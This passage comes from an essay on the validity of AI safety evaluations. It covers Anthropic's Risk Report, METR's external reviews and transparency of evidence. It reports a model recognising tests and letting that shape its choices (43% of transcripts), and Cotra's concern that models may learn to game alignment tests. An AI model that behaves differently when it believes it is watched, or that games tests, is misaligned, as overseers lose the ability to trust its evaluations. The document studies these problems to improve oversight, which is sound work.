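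Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, and they don't cover tests of a model's own behaviour. Those tests raise the same questions, starting with whether the setting was what the investigators thought it was. In the cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, so anyone who relied on the written description would have misunderstood the test.

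Tests also differ from deployment in that a model can be aware it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the document Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated audit classed 43% of the test transcripts as ones where the model regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

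In terms of the four tasks from the first section, Anthropic has noticed the difference and has some evidence that it modifies the effect, but hasn't estimated by how much. The direction is also unclear. The test could understate the risk if a model that recognises it behaves better than it would in deployment, or overstate the risk if the model misbehaves because it believes nothing is real. To find out, investigators would have to compare the model's behaviour on similar tasks with and without the signs of a test.

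Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on such judgements. It assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which broadly means a model acting in ways its developers would find unacceptable. One of its arguments is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument transports a result from one population of models to another. The report's listed limitations include two possible effect modifiers: relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and awareness of being tested might be more common than Anthropic believes.

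*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were in much the same position as someone reviewing a trial report who can't visit the clinic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

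The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the assessment, an example of a model weighing evidence for people. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz shares a concern from Claude's review that developers tend to manage whatever they know they will measure. Claude can evidently find weaknesses in an argument about models like itself. But it comes from the same developer as the models under assessment and may share their blind spots, so its agreement should be treated as weaker evidence than a flaw it finds.

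Better access to evidence does not always settle what it means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more of the company's internal evidence. Much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers can't interpret it themselves.

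Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement. She points out that it is hard to tell whether a model did well on an alignment test because its training had taught it to game such tests. Publication would also help model debaters, who could quote a transcript or test prompt instead of arguing from a summary. It would help less to show whether a difference between test and deployment changes the model's behaviour, because that requires tests in both conditions.
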